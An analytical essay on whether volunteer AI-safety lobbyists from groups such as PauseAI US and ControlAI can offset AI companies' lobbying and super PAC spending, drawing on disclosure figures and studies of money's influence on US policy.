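# Can unpaid AI safety volunteers offset the technology industry's lobbying budgets?

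## Paid lobbyists, visiting constituents and the case for volunteers

Lobbying is the attempt to influence legislation by speaking or writing to the people who make it. In the United States, companies, unions, charities and private citizens all lobby. They talk mostly to staffers, who work in a legislator's office, brief the legislator, draft bills and advise on votes. Clients pay professional lobbyists to do this work, either as their own employees (in-house) or through a hired firm (contract). Volunteer lobbyists are unpaid people who ask legislators or their staff to support or oppose a policy, usually in a meeting that an advocacy group has arranged. Most volunteers visit the offices that represent them, so they come as constituents, people who live in the legislator's district or state.

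Technology companies lobby Congress on AI rules, while groups that fear advanced AI could escape human control train ordinary people to visit the same offices. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that by December 2026 advocacy groups, technical experts and even some industry leaders were urging Congress to step in, with Democrats about to take control of it and President Trump hostile to anything that might slow the industry. The companies have much larger budgets, but the case for volunteers is that money influences legislators less than people suppose and voters from their districts influence them more.

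### The professional's week

The legal definition of lobbying covers far more than meetings, and it gives a fair idea of how a professional lobbyist spends her time. Under the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) of the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, "lobbying activities" include contacts with officials, the planning, research and background work behind those contacts, and coordination with other lobbyists. Monitoring a bill also counts if the lobbyist expects to contact someone about it later.

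Those conversations often depend on existing relationships. One filing that ProPublica reproduces lists a lobbyist who had been chief of staff to two House members. The officials' guidance describes a similar, hypothetical case in which a former chief of staff, now at a law firm, phones the member she used to work for and asks only about a bill's status. The officials would presume that the call was part of an effort to influence him, because of who is calling.

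Professional lobbyists can also move quickly to wherever the decision is being made. In March 2026, after the White House published its AI framework, lobbyists told Bloomberg Government that they would turn more of their attention to Congress (*K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going*, 2026). They can also bring congressional staffers to meet them. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies.

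### Who has to file

The Lobbying Disclosure Act makes part of this work public. Congress aimed it at professionals, who must disclose their clients, issues and pay, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure*. A person counts as a lobbyist if a client employs or retains her for financial or other compensation, she makes more than one lobbying contact, and she spends at least 20 percent of her time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. Her firm or employer then registers and files quarterly disclosure reports.

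A lobbying firm need not register for a client that brings it $3,500 or less in a quarter, and an organisation with in-house lobbyists need not register if its lobbying expenses for the quarter are $16,000 or less. Those amounts hold until January 1, 2029, according to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements*. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House give the example of a company employee who spends 25% of her time on one legislative issue and contacts one congressman in June. The company does not have to register at that point. When she contacts him again in August, she becomes a lobbyist and the company has 45 days to register.

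These tests do not apply to a citizen speaking for herself, because she has no client and is not paid. She can visit as many offices as she likes, as often as they will see her, without filing anything. The same is true of a volunteer trained by an advocacy group, as long as the group does not compensate her.

A nonprofit must, however, register once its paid staff meet the tests and its spending passes the threshold, although the Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds* (2025) describes an optional way of counting that may keep an employee under the 20 percent line. Anyone can look up what a registered company spends on lobbying each quarter, but no filing records volunteers' hours, so the only figures for those come from the groups themselves.

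### A lobby day

PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide*, by Felix De Simone, an organising director, takes a complete beginner through the process. She requests a meeting four to six weeks ahead and looks up the legislator's committees and past statements on AI. The meeting lasts about half an hour, with five minutes for introductions, ten for the problem and how it affects her, five for the "ask" (a specific request, such as co-sponsoring a named bill) and ten for questions to the staffer. She probably won't meet the legislator, and the staffer probably won't commit to anything. She sends thanks immediately, repeats the request two weeks later and tries to get another meeting after a month or more. De Simone prefers the Washington office to the district one because policy staff work in Washington, while district staff mostly help constituents with individual problems.

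A lobby day packs many such meetings into one trip. PauseAI US planned its first national lobby day, PauseCon, for April 11–14, 2026, with workshops, visits to participants' House and Senate offices and a demonstration outside the Capitol. In *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant recalls that De Simone booked meetings for at least sixty people, and that volunteers who could not get a slot dropped in anyway to leave papers and collect a contact before going home. One local leader for PauseAI US spends five to ten hours a week on the cause, some of it organising rather than lobbying legislators.

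### The groups and their requests

PauseAI US wants an international treaty to pause development of the most capable AI systems until it is safe to continue. The organization reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 50 local groups in 25 states. Its volunteers at PauseCon also asked lawmakers to speak publicly about the risk of human extinction and, as a compromise, to back the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bipartisan Senate bill for federal testing of advanced systems.

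ControlAI wants a global ban on superintelligence, AI that would outperform people in most fields, and refuses to support measures that do not address extinction risk, such as a moratorium on data centres. It has helped constituents send over 195,000 messages to their representatives and has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff. Its own team gives the briefings, rather than volunteers, and the difference may matter. In Britain, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* estimates that more than 10,000 emails from subscribers led to only five to ten parliamentary signatures on ControlAI's campaign statement.

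Sneha Revanur founded Encode as a youth organisation when she was fifteen. Qureshi, introducing an interview with her, describes a coalition that now includes conservative family groups, bereaved mothers, Hollywood actors and safety researchers. Encode holds weeks of action on Capitol Hill, and its requests are milder, such as California's SB 53, which it co-sponsored. According to Encode's *New open letter raises the pressure on OpenAI to answer key questions*, the law requires the largest developers to publish safety information and report major safety incidents to the state, and forbids them to punish whistleblowers.

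Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026, trains volunteer leaders who recruit their own teams. It wants a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that humans cannot control, and it is organising mainly for the 2028 presidential primaries.

By autumn 2026, bills in Congress covered much of this range. The strictest, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would ban superintelligence outright and halt the development of systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The FRONTIER Act, from a Democrat and a Republican in the House, calls among other things for independent evaluators of frontier models, as CBS News reported in *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows*. Proposals for audits and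 a federal "kill switch", which CBS News listed in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, fall between the two.

### What "offset" means

Volunteers offset industry lobbying if they bring a bill's outcome close to what it would have been without that lobbying. Let *a* be a bill's chance of passing if neither side lobbies, *b* its chance if only the industry does, and *c* its chance if the industry and the volunteers both do. The share that volunteers offset is then

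(*c* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

In an invented example, a bill to require outside testing has a 40 percent chance of passing if companies don't lobby against it and a 10 percent chance if they do. Volunteers who raise the chance from 10 to 35 percent recover 25 of the 30 lost points, or five-sixths, while volunteers who raise it to 12 percent recover a fifteenth. The formula also works for a bill the industry wants, such as a federal pre-emption law, which would block states from making their own rules. In that case *a* is lower than *b*, and the volunteers are trying to reduce the chance of passage. Lobbyists also change the text of bills, so one can do the same calculation for any single provision.

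Only one of the three situations ever happens, so a win proves little. PauseAI US counts 500 of its supporters' calls "toward successfully preventing AI regulation preemption", but the failure of pre-emption does not reveal what would have happened without the calls. A loss is just as hard to interpret, because volunteers could fully offset the industry's lobbying and still lose to a presidential veto. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a strong AI bill in the Congress that meets in January 2027 would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes to override a veto. Companies are also not always on the opposing side. In September 2026 OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, as IAPP reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and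 beyond*.

Shifting public debate is a separate goal, and for some groups the main one. PauseAI US expects most of its good effect to come from moving the Overton window, the range of policies that people treat as respectable. That could help a later bill a great deal without offsetting any industry lobbying on a current one. The group's main request is for a treaty, and its success on that cannot be measured yet because no such treaty exists for the Senate to vote on.

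Finally, access means getting a meeting, and a group can have plenty of it without influencing the result. *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives*, by the founder of the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, describes two to six hours of work a week, a handful of member organisations that include the local League of Women Voters, and a continuing relationship with the staff of one House member. The aide who covers AI welcomes the coalition's updates. The founder also reports that this work has not led to a law or a public statement from the member, so the coalition has not yet offset industry lobbying on any bill. It is less than a year old, and the founder sees the relationship as a sign of results to come, which it may be.

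### The argument

De Simone argues that if PauseAI US stayed away from Congress, it would leave lobbying to people who say that AI is an arms race to win. This is a reason to send volunteers as long as they do some good. The claim that they can offset the industry's budgets is much stronger, and the argument for it has five steps.

1. The industry has far more money. Disclosure reports showing that safety groups spend sums of the same order would refute this. Campaign money comes on top: Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* cites $52.6 million in safe seats alone from two AI-linked super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on elections, though one of the two is aligned with Anthropic and the other opposes strong safety rules.

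2. Money predicts policy outcomes only weakly. This is false if the side with the bigger lobbying budget usually wins, or usually gets the text it wants, after allowing for the advantage of the status quo, the policy in force if no new law passes.

3. Constituents have a standing that paid lobbyists lack, because legislators need their votes. This is false if offices give a lobbyist with the same facts the same weight, or if companies can borrow the standing. The second possibility is a real one. In the official example above, the employee's supervisor sends her to the congressman for the district where the company has its headquarters.

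4. Offices act on that standing. In a Congressional Management Foundation survey that AGU's *Meet with lawmakers* cites to encourage scientists, 97 percent of congressional staff said constituent visits to the Washington office have "some" or "a lot" of influence on an undecided member. That is what staff say about influence. The premise would fail if legislators whom researchers picked at random to receive constituent contact went on to vote just like the rest.

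5. So volunteers can offset the money. A run of bills on which volunteers turned up in force and the outcome still stayed where the industry's lobbying had put it would refute this.

The conclusion does not follow from the first four premises alone, because none of them compares the size of the effects. A constituent's visit might influence an office a little, while a year of professional lobbying might influence it a lot. The implications of premise 2 also depend on why money predicts outcomes only weakly. If lobbying changes little, volunteers have little to offset, but they also have less reason to expect much from their own lobbying. If companies spend most on the fights they are most likely to lose, lobbying may still matter a great deal.

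Timing may also matter. Shaw says the aides on the Austin trip included people drafting a federal AI bill, while the sample request in PauseAI's guide is for a member to co-sponsor an existing bill.

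## How much more the AI industry spends

The premise that the industry has far more money than the volunteers is the easiest of the five to check, because the companies' disclosure reports are public. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any Big Tech firm. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million in the same quarter.

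The table compares those amounts with earlier quarters, in millions of dollars. The first-quarter amounts come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Munis' *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (2026). The second-quarter amounts come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Quartz (2026). A dash means these articles give no amount for that quarter.

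| Company | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | about 8.0 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Google | – | 2.9 | 3.57 | – |
| Nvidia | – | – | – | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | 0.36 | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 0.56 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.53 |

Anthropic spent almost six times as much on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2025, and OpenAI spent nearly three times as much. Nvidia's spending rose from $640,000 in all of 2024 to about $6 million in 2025. Meta's spending has fallen, and because Meta spends so much more than the labs, the combined total for Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI hardly changed over the first three quarters of 2026, at $9.7 million, $9.2 million and $9.5 million. The AI labs have had record quarters, but volunteers already faced most of this money before the labs started lobbying.

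The companies also have many more paid people. According to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had a total of 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet had 88 and Meta 86. The 307 are not all full-time, since part-timers can meet the 20 percent test, and 30 of them work for outside firms that represent two or more of the six companies. OpenAI's count rose from three in 2023 to 18 in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics.

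### What the totals cover

A quarterly report covers everything a company lobbied on. In the second quarter Meta's lobbyists worked on online child safety, privacy and energy infrastructure as well as AI transparency, and Microsoft's topics in the first quarter included tax and software patents, according to Axios. Companies don't have to divide their spending by issue, so nobody outside Meta knows how much of the $5.9 million went to AI. Anthropic and OpenAI lobby mostly on AI, but much of that lobbying has little to do with safety bills. Anthropic spent the first half of 2026 in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and then the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it. Lobbying on those two issues presumably accounts for some of its record spending.

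The companies don't all use the same definition of lobbying either. A company can report its spending under the definition in the Lobbying Disclosure Act or the one in the Internal Revenue Code. The tax definition includes state lobbying and appeals to the general public about legislation, which the Act's leaves out, but it covers fewer executive branch officials. Nvidia used the tax definition, while Anthropic and OpenAI used the Act's, so Nvidia's $2.15 million may include some state lobbying and isn't exactly comparable with the other two figures.

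The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, put the three companies' third-quarter lobbying at $7.5 million, but their published amounts add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to this difference in definitions. Mixed definitions make the sum inexact, but they can't make three published numbers add up to more, so POGO must have counted something else. A similar gap seems to exist in the second quarter, for which POGO's reported growth of 23 percent implies a total of about $6.1 million, while the companies' own figures come to roughly $4.5 million.

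One possible cause is that fees to outside lobbying firms were counted twice. A company's report should already include those fees, and the firms report them again as income. Infobae doesn't say whether POGO added the two. The plain sum of $5.8 million is the safer figure.

The largest number in this debate is also based on outside firms' income. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter. Bloomberg Government searched the firms' reports for keywords and added up the income on every report that matched. The keywords include "robotics", "autonomous vehicles" and "smart glasses", and the total includes a client's whole fee even if the firm also lobbied for that client on subjects other than AI.

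The $130 million also includes spending by the AI companies' opponents. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants copyright protection against AI developers, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, about as much as Nvidia did. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did. So $130 million is a reasonable measure of how much lobbying AI generates, but a poor measure of what the AI industry spends against regulation. It also leaves out spending on companies' in-house lobbyists, which would raise the industry's total.

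These numbers leave out some spending. Trade associations file their own reports, and the Data Center Coalition, which represents companies that build data centres, spent $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier. Issue One's total for that quarter, covering 11 technology companies plus trade associations, was $20 million. Munis points out that these are federal figures and that the companies also spend heavily on state and local politics. Public relations firms don't have to register unless they lobby, and think tanks that take company money don't report it as lobbying. Even a lobbying firm's advice can go unreported. The defence company TurbineOne told Bloomberg Government that Forbes Tate, a large lobbying firm, helps it with its AI messaging, but Forbes Tate hasn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody discloses the fees.

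### What the volunteer groups have

Elmore, who founded and runs PauseAI US, published a budget while raising money for 2025. It lists $260,000 a year for salaries, $7,500 to $15,000 for events and about $24,000 for operating costs such as software, insurance and bookkeeping, for a total of just under $300,000. At its third-quarter rate, Meta spends that much on federal lobbying in less than five days. The salary budget would pay for perhaps two to four people. A single grant can matter a great deal to an organisation this size. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI risk, published a $200,000 grant to PauseAI US.

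The international organisation PauseAI is a separate body with its own leadership, so its figures are separate too. Its roadmap page lists more than 2,000 Discord members but only a little over 100 volunteers. Its finances look precarious. A commenter on the fundraising post *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* asked how it planned to tell chapter organisers that it had money only until October.

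Comparing cash alone is unfair to volunteer groups, which run on unpaid time. If 60 people, about the number for whom De Simone booked meetings at PauseCon, each gave three eight-hour days to a lobby day, they would contribute 1,440 hours, worth $72,000 at an assumed $50 an hour. Those days include training and preparation, which are fair to count because the companies' reports also include research and planning. Meta spends $72,000 in a little over a day. To match the $11.7 million that Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent in the third quarter, volunteers would need about 160 lobby days of that size in three months, or roughly 9,700 people giving three days each. The hourly rate is a guess, but even at $500 an hour the volunteers' time would be worth $720,000, less than half of what OpenAI spent in the quarter.

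The local leaders whom PauseAI US trains also run events, collect petitions and set up meetings with legislators in their home districts. If each of its 50 or so groups has one unpaid leader who works the five to ten hours a week that PauseAI US asks for, all year round, together they give 13,000 to 26,000 hours, worth $650,000 to $1.3 million at $50 an hour. That is two to four times the organisation's cash budget. Even if every hour of flyering and protest counts as lobbying, adding the budget and one lobby day brings the total to at most about $1.7 million a year, which is less than Anthropic spent in the second quarter alone.

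### Companies on both sides

Some of the industry's money supports regulation, although these comparisons and many advocates treat the industry as one opponent. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation and no accountability, but Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, a group that opposes federal pre-emption of state AI laws, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called pre-emption "too blunt".

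The companies also oppose each other in the states. Munis reports that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to protect developers of the most advanced models from liability even if their systems killed or seriously injured 100 people or did more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans and would set up a system for reporting catastrophic risks.

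The companies also disagree about export controls. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Amodei has met Senator Elizabeth Warren to support a ban on sending powerful Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia lobbies on the same rules, presumably from the other side, since it sells the chips. Some of the spending in POGO's total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia therefore cancels out.

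OpenAI's position on regulation is harder to classify. It has asked for mandatory national requirements, and in the third quarter it lobbied on cybersecurity evaluations for its most advanced models and on frameworks for safety oversight. But its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay" AI development. OpenAI says the gift was personal, and Brockman has written that supporting AI does not mean opposing regulation. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to counter Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders say they support regulation without meaning it, because they know where public opinion is.

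David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would suit it. If he is right, Anthropic may stop being an ally once it has the rules it wants, but for now its lobbying reduces the opposition to those rules.

How much this helps the volunteers depends on what they ask for. On pre-emption, or on a law that makes developers publish safety plans, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is already lobbying on their side. But the Anthropic and OpenAI positions described here do not include support for the pause that PauseAI US wants or the ban that ControlAI wants. So the groups with the most demanding requests also have the fewest wealthy allies, and their volunteers would have to offset nearly all the industry's lobbying on their own.

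### Election money

Super PACs must report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) what they spend on ads for or against candidates, which the law calls independent expenditures. The main pro-industry super PAC is Leading the Future. Besides the Brockmans' gift, it received $50 million from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm. Its main rival is Public First, a network that supports candidates who favour stricter rules. The network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

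By one count, super PACs on the AI industry's side have spent less than their opponents. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that, as of November 6, 2026, they had made $27.9 million in independent expenditures, while super PACs that favour AI safety or oppose the industry's power had made $44.4 million. The totals come from a tracker run by Transformer, a publication about AI policy. The tracker uses FEC data for a list of committees that Transformer chose (*About This Tracker*). Around April, it had the industry's side ahead by $8.15 million to $3.56 million (Transformer, 2026).

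The $27.9 million is probably too low. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports, citing TechCrunch, that Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries alone. Gage's guide lists another $3.2 million that the network spent on Darline Graham's Senate campaign in South Carolina, bringing the total to more than $30 million. Citation Needed, which also tracks political spending, counts $37.3 million in independent expenditures by the Leading the Future network. Against that figure, the safety side is still ahead, but by about a fifth instead of more than half.

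Adding up FEC filings can also easily overstate spending, because money that one committee transfers to another is counted again when the second committee buys ads. Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028* (2026) summarises Leading the Future's report up to October 14. The committee had taken in $75.98 million and paid out $52.16 million, of which $47 million went to other committees. It made no independent expenditures itself, and its affiliates bought the ads.

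NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, which is close to the committee's total payments, while Public First spent more than $63 million by its own account. Neither figure measures the same thing as the tracker's, but by these figures the safety side also spent more, by about a sixth. The committees' post-election reports, due on December 3, should settle some of the differences.

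A super PAC's spending is a better guide than the fundraising totals it announces. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140 million, nearly twice what the main committee's FEC report showed six months later. Some of the difference may be money held by affiliated groups that don't have to disclose their donors, and some was only promised. The Brockmans backed out of giving a second $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

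Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for and against one New York candidate, Alex Bores. The AI super PACs then put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become.

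Counting state elections could reverse the result. Meta announced $20 million for a super PAC in California and $45 million for another that works on state races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The tracker covers federal elections, so it doesn't count this money. If Meta spent just over a quarter of the $65 million, adding that to the tracker's figures would put the industry ahead, unless the safety side also spent heavily in the states.

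The safety side's money doesn't belong to the volunteers. Much of it came from Anthropic, wealthy individuals and technology workers. In *AI safety money floods into political races*, Curi (2026) names donors including researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and a cryptocurrency investor who feared that industry spending would frighten candidates into silence. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit on the condition that none of it go to elections, so that gift shouldn't be counted in the safety side's election spending. These donors want regulation, but few of them have endorsed the treaty PauseAI US wants. Even so, candidates who support safety rules now have somebody to pay for ads when Leading the Future attacks them, which makes it less risky to agree to a volunteer's request.

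### Which advantages are real

AI companies outspend safety groups on lobbying by at least several to one, even when volunteers' time is valued generously. The gap would probably still be large if the filings separated AI from other lobbying. Anthropic and OpenAI, which lobby mainly on AI, spent $3.6 million in the third quarter alone. The companies also employ people who lobby every week of the year, which a group that can afford two to four salaries can't do.

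The premise that the AI industry spends more is false, or at best unproven, for the 2026 federal elections. AI companies also disagree about which laws they want. A volunteer who asks her senator to vote against pre-emption is opposed by Leading the Future's donors but has Anthropic on her side. If she asks for a ban on superintelligence, she should expect the professional lobbyists to oppose her.

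## Whether lobbying money predicts who wins

If lobbying money predicts policy outcomes only weakly, the gap between the industry's budgets and the volunteers' matters less than it seems to. The main evidence comes from the largest study of its kind. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 federal issues for about four years each and found that the side with more money won about half the time. The researchers did not conclude that money is useless, and some of their results suggest that it helped.

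### Choosing the 98 issues

Journalists tend to write about lobbying scandals, and many earlier scholars had studied only bills that reached a floor vote, so the researchers wanted a sample of what lobbyists actually work on. They drew organisations at random from lobbying disclosure reports, giving more active organisations a higher chance of selection. They asked one in-house lobbyist at each organisation which federal issue she had worked on most recently, and used that issue as a case. They left hired lobbyists out of this step because they feared that these lobbyists wouldn't talk without a client's approval.

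The study drew on interviews with 315 people between 1999 and 2002. Its issues ranged from normal trade relations with China to the commercial trade in bear organs. More than 70 percent had no television news coverage, and 51 reached a floor vote in either chamber, so a study limited to recorded votes would have missed almost half of them.

For each issue, the researchers listed everyone who played a major part and grouped those who wanted the same outcome into a side, whether or not they worked together. A side could include a company, a charity, a committee chair and the president. About 40 percent of the 2,221 advocates were government officials. There were 214 sides. Most issues had two, one seeking a change and one defending existing policy, but 16 had only one.

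### Counting resources and wins

The researchers then gathered data on each interest group's resources. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), an earlier conference paper from the same project, lists the measures, including six months of lobbying spending, campaign contributions over two election cycles, membership, and the number of a group's lobbyists who had been federal officials in the previous two years. The researchers added budget, staff, assets and income for associations, and sales, income and number of employees for companies. They also counted allies in government, but only officials who actively worked for the side, not members of Congress who would simply have voted its way.

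Businesses had far more of most of these resources. The average company in the study spent $1.05 million on lobbying in six months, while the average citizen group spent $178,000.

Each side received one score at the end of the Congress in which the interviews took place and another two years later. A side scored 2 if it got what it wanted, 1 if it got part of it and 0 if it got nothing. A side that wanted to keep existing policy scored 2 if the policy didn't change. A second measure gave more weight to sides that sought and won bigger changes.

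After four years, policy had not changed on 58 of the 98 issues, had changed modestly on 13, and had changed significantly on 27. The synopsis of the book by Baumgartner and colleagues describes this result as 60 percent of lobbying campaigns failing to change policy despite millions of dollars spent. That is slightly misleading, because many of the lobbyists on those 58 issues were paid to prevent change, and they succeeded.

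### The richer side won about half the time

For each issue, the researchers checked whether the side with more of a given resource got the outcome it wanted. They also calculated the correlation between each resource and success across the sides. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the resource doesn't help to predict success. The correlations below are for success after four years.

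| Resource | Issues compared | Side with more of it won | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee leaders and department officials as allies | 55 | 56% | 0.17 |
| Former officials as lobbyists | 40 | 55% | 0.10 |
| Associations' finances | 64 | 55% | 0.11 |
| Membership | 64 | 53% | 0.01 |
| Lobbying spending | 64 | 52% | 0.07 |
| Companies' finances | 37 | 48% | 0.10 |
| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47% | 0.09 |
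| Party leaders or White House as allies | 31 | 45% | 0.13 |

None of the percentages differs from 50 by more than chance could explain, and only the correlation for mid-level allies is statistically significant. Baumgartner and colleagues say that if money bought influence, the richer side should win 80 percent of the time, or at least 60.

The better-funded side won on 52 percent of the 64 issues, but with so few issues its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 64 percent. The data therefore rule out a rate of 80 percent but not 60. The comparison also treats a side that spent slightly more the same as one that spent ten times as much. On most of the issues the two sides had similar resources, and a small lead shouldn't affect the outcome much even if money matters.

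Membership size predicted the winner no better than money did. The side with more members won 53 percent of the time, which is discouraging for volunteer groups that expect a large membership to be more effective than money.

### What "less than five percent" means

According to the book's synopsis, resources explain less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. If "explain" has its usual statistical meaning, that share is the square of the correlation between resources and success, so the correlation would be at most about 0.22.

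That sounds negligible, but it can describe a real advantage. Suppose that half of all sides are rich, half are poor, and half of all sides win. If the correlation is *r*, then

rich sides' chance of winning = 0.5 + *r*/2.

If the correlation between money and winning is 0.22, the richer side has a 61 percent chance of winning and the poorer side has a 39 percent chance. The smallest gap the researchers would have taken as a sign of influence was a 60–40 split, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.2 and explains only 4 percent of the variation in outcomes. Money can therefore explain "less than five percent" of the variation even if the richer side wins three times in five.

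The correlations the researchers found for lobbying spending are smaller, between 0.03 and 0.10 depending on the measure of success. On the same assumptions, they would give the richer sides a 52 to 55 percent chance of winning. But with 191 sides, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be distinguishable from zero, so the study is too small to tell a modest effect of money from no effect.

### Where money did help

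Later in the book, the researchers use a better measure. They combine ten indicators of a side's strength into one index and subtract its opponents' total. They then estimate the side's chance of success, holding constant other factors such as allies in Congress and the position of the White House.

On this measure, resources helped. For sides defending existing policy, moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of relative resources raised the chance of full success after two years from 76 to 94 percent. For sides seeking change, the same move raised the chance of getting at least some change from 17 to 32 percent. After four years, the advantage was weaker for the defenders and gone for those seeking change.

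The White House's position mattered more. With other factors at typical values, a side seeking change had a 24 percent chance of success within two years if the administration stayed out, and a 6 percent chance if it defended existing policy. A side defending existing policy had an 88 percent chance of keeping it if the administration didn't push for change, and a 29 percent chance if it did. These estimates come from small samples (63 sides defending policy and 107 seeking change) under two presidents, so they are better evidence of which factors matter most than of the exact odds.

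The two sides had very unequal resources on only 19 of the 98 issues. The side seeking change had far more on twelve of these, and policy changed on five. The side defending existing policy had far more on the other seven, and policy changed on one. The researchers conclude that the wealthier side tends to win such contests, but these numbers don't clearly support that. Five out of twelve is 42 percent, almost exactly the rate of change across all 98 issues. The defenders did better, keeping the existing policy on six of seven issues, but since most policies survived anyway, they would do at least that well by chance about one time in seven.

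One of the contests resembles a fight between AI volunteers and AI companies. ACT UP, an AIDS protest group, had no lobbyists, made no campaign contributions and, according to its website, had no paid staff. It wanted a law allowing cheap generic AIDS drugs to be made for Africa without a fee to the original manufacturers. Its main opponent was PhRMA, the drug companies' trade association and one of the best-funded groups in the study. Many other citizen groups joined ACT UP's side, while few organisations joined PhRMA's. The industry's side still had more resources, but its lead was much smaller than PhRMA's lead over ACT UP alone. Congress dropped the provision from a trade bill, and the activists got their policy only because President Clinton agreed with them and put it into effect by executive order.

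### Do other studies agree?

*Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying*, a 2015 follow-up on the same issues, separates those on which business faced opposition from those on which it didn't. When it had opponents, business was less likely than citizen groups to reach its goals. When nobody opposed it, business did much better than other unopposed groups, and after four years it had succeeded 89 percent of the time. The researchers' own summary for the political science site Good Authority, however, describes the opposed cases as a tie, with business doing worse than citizen groups under Clinton.

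Volunteers may gain most by opposing things that nobody else opposes, but it is hard to conclude that from the unopposed issues, which were different to begin with. Many were technical, such as money for an army helicopter, and had no opponents because few people objected to them. An opponent might not have changed much.

The type of citizen coalition also seems to matter. In the 2009 book, business beat labour unions on nine of the eleven issues where they opposed each other. On sixteen other issues, business stood alone against citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations, winning nine and losing seven. These 27 issues are too few to show much.

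Amy McKay's *Buying Policy?* (2012) reached a similar result from different data, finding little direct relationship between lobbyists' resources and their success. It also found that better-funded lobbyists tended to have certain traits and use certain tactics, some of which were associated with success. Money may therefore work indirectly, by paying for lobbyists and tactics that are more likely to succeed. If so, a statistical model that holds those traits and tactics constant will understate money's importance.

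Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page seem to contradict all this. For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), they collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in national policy, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They compared the results with the opinions of average and affluent Americans and the positions of a fixed list of powerful interest groups and industries. Proposals had a 16 percent chance of adoption when those groups were strongly opposed and a 47 percent chance when they were strongly in favour. The opinions of average citizens made almost no difference once the opinions of affluent citizens and the positions of the groups were held constant. Business groups had nearly twice as much weight as mass-membership groups.

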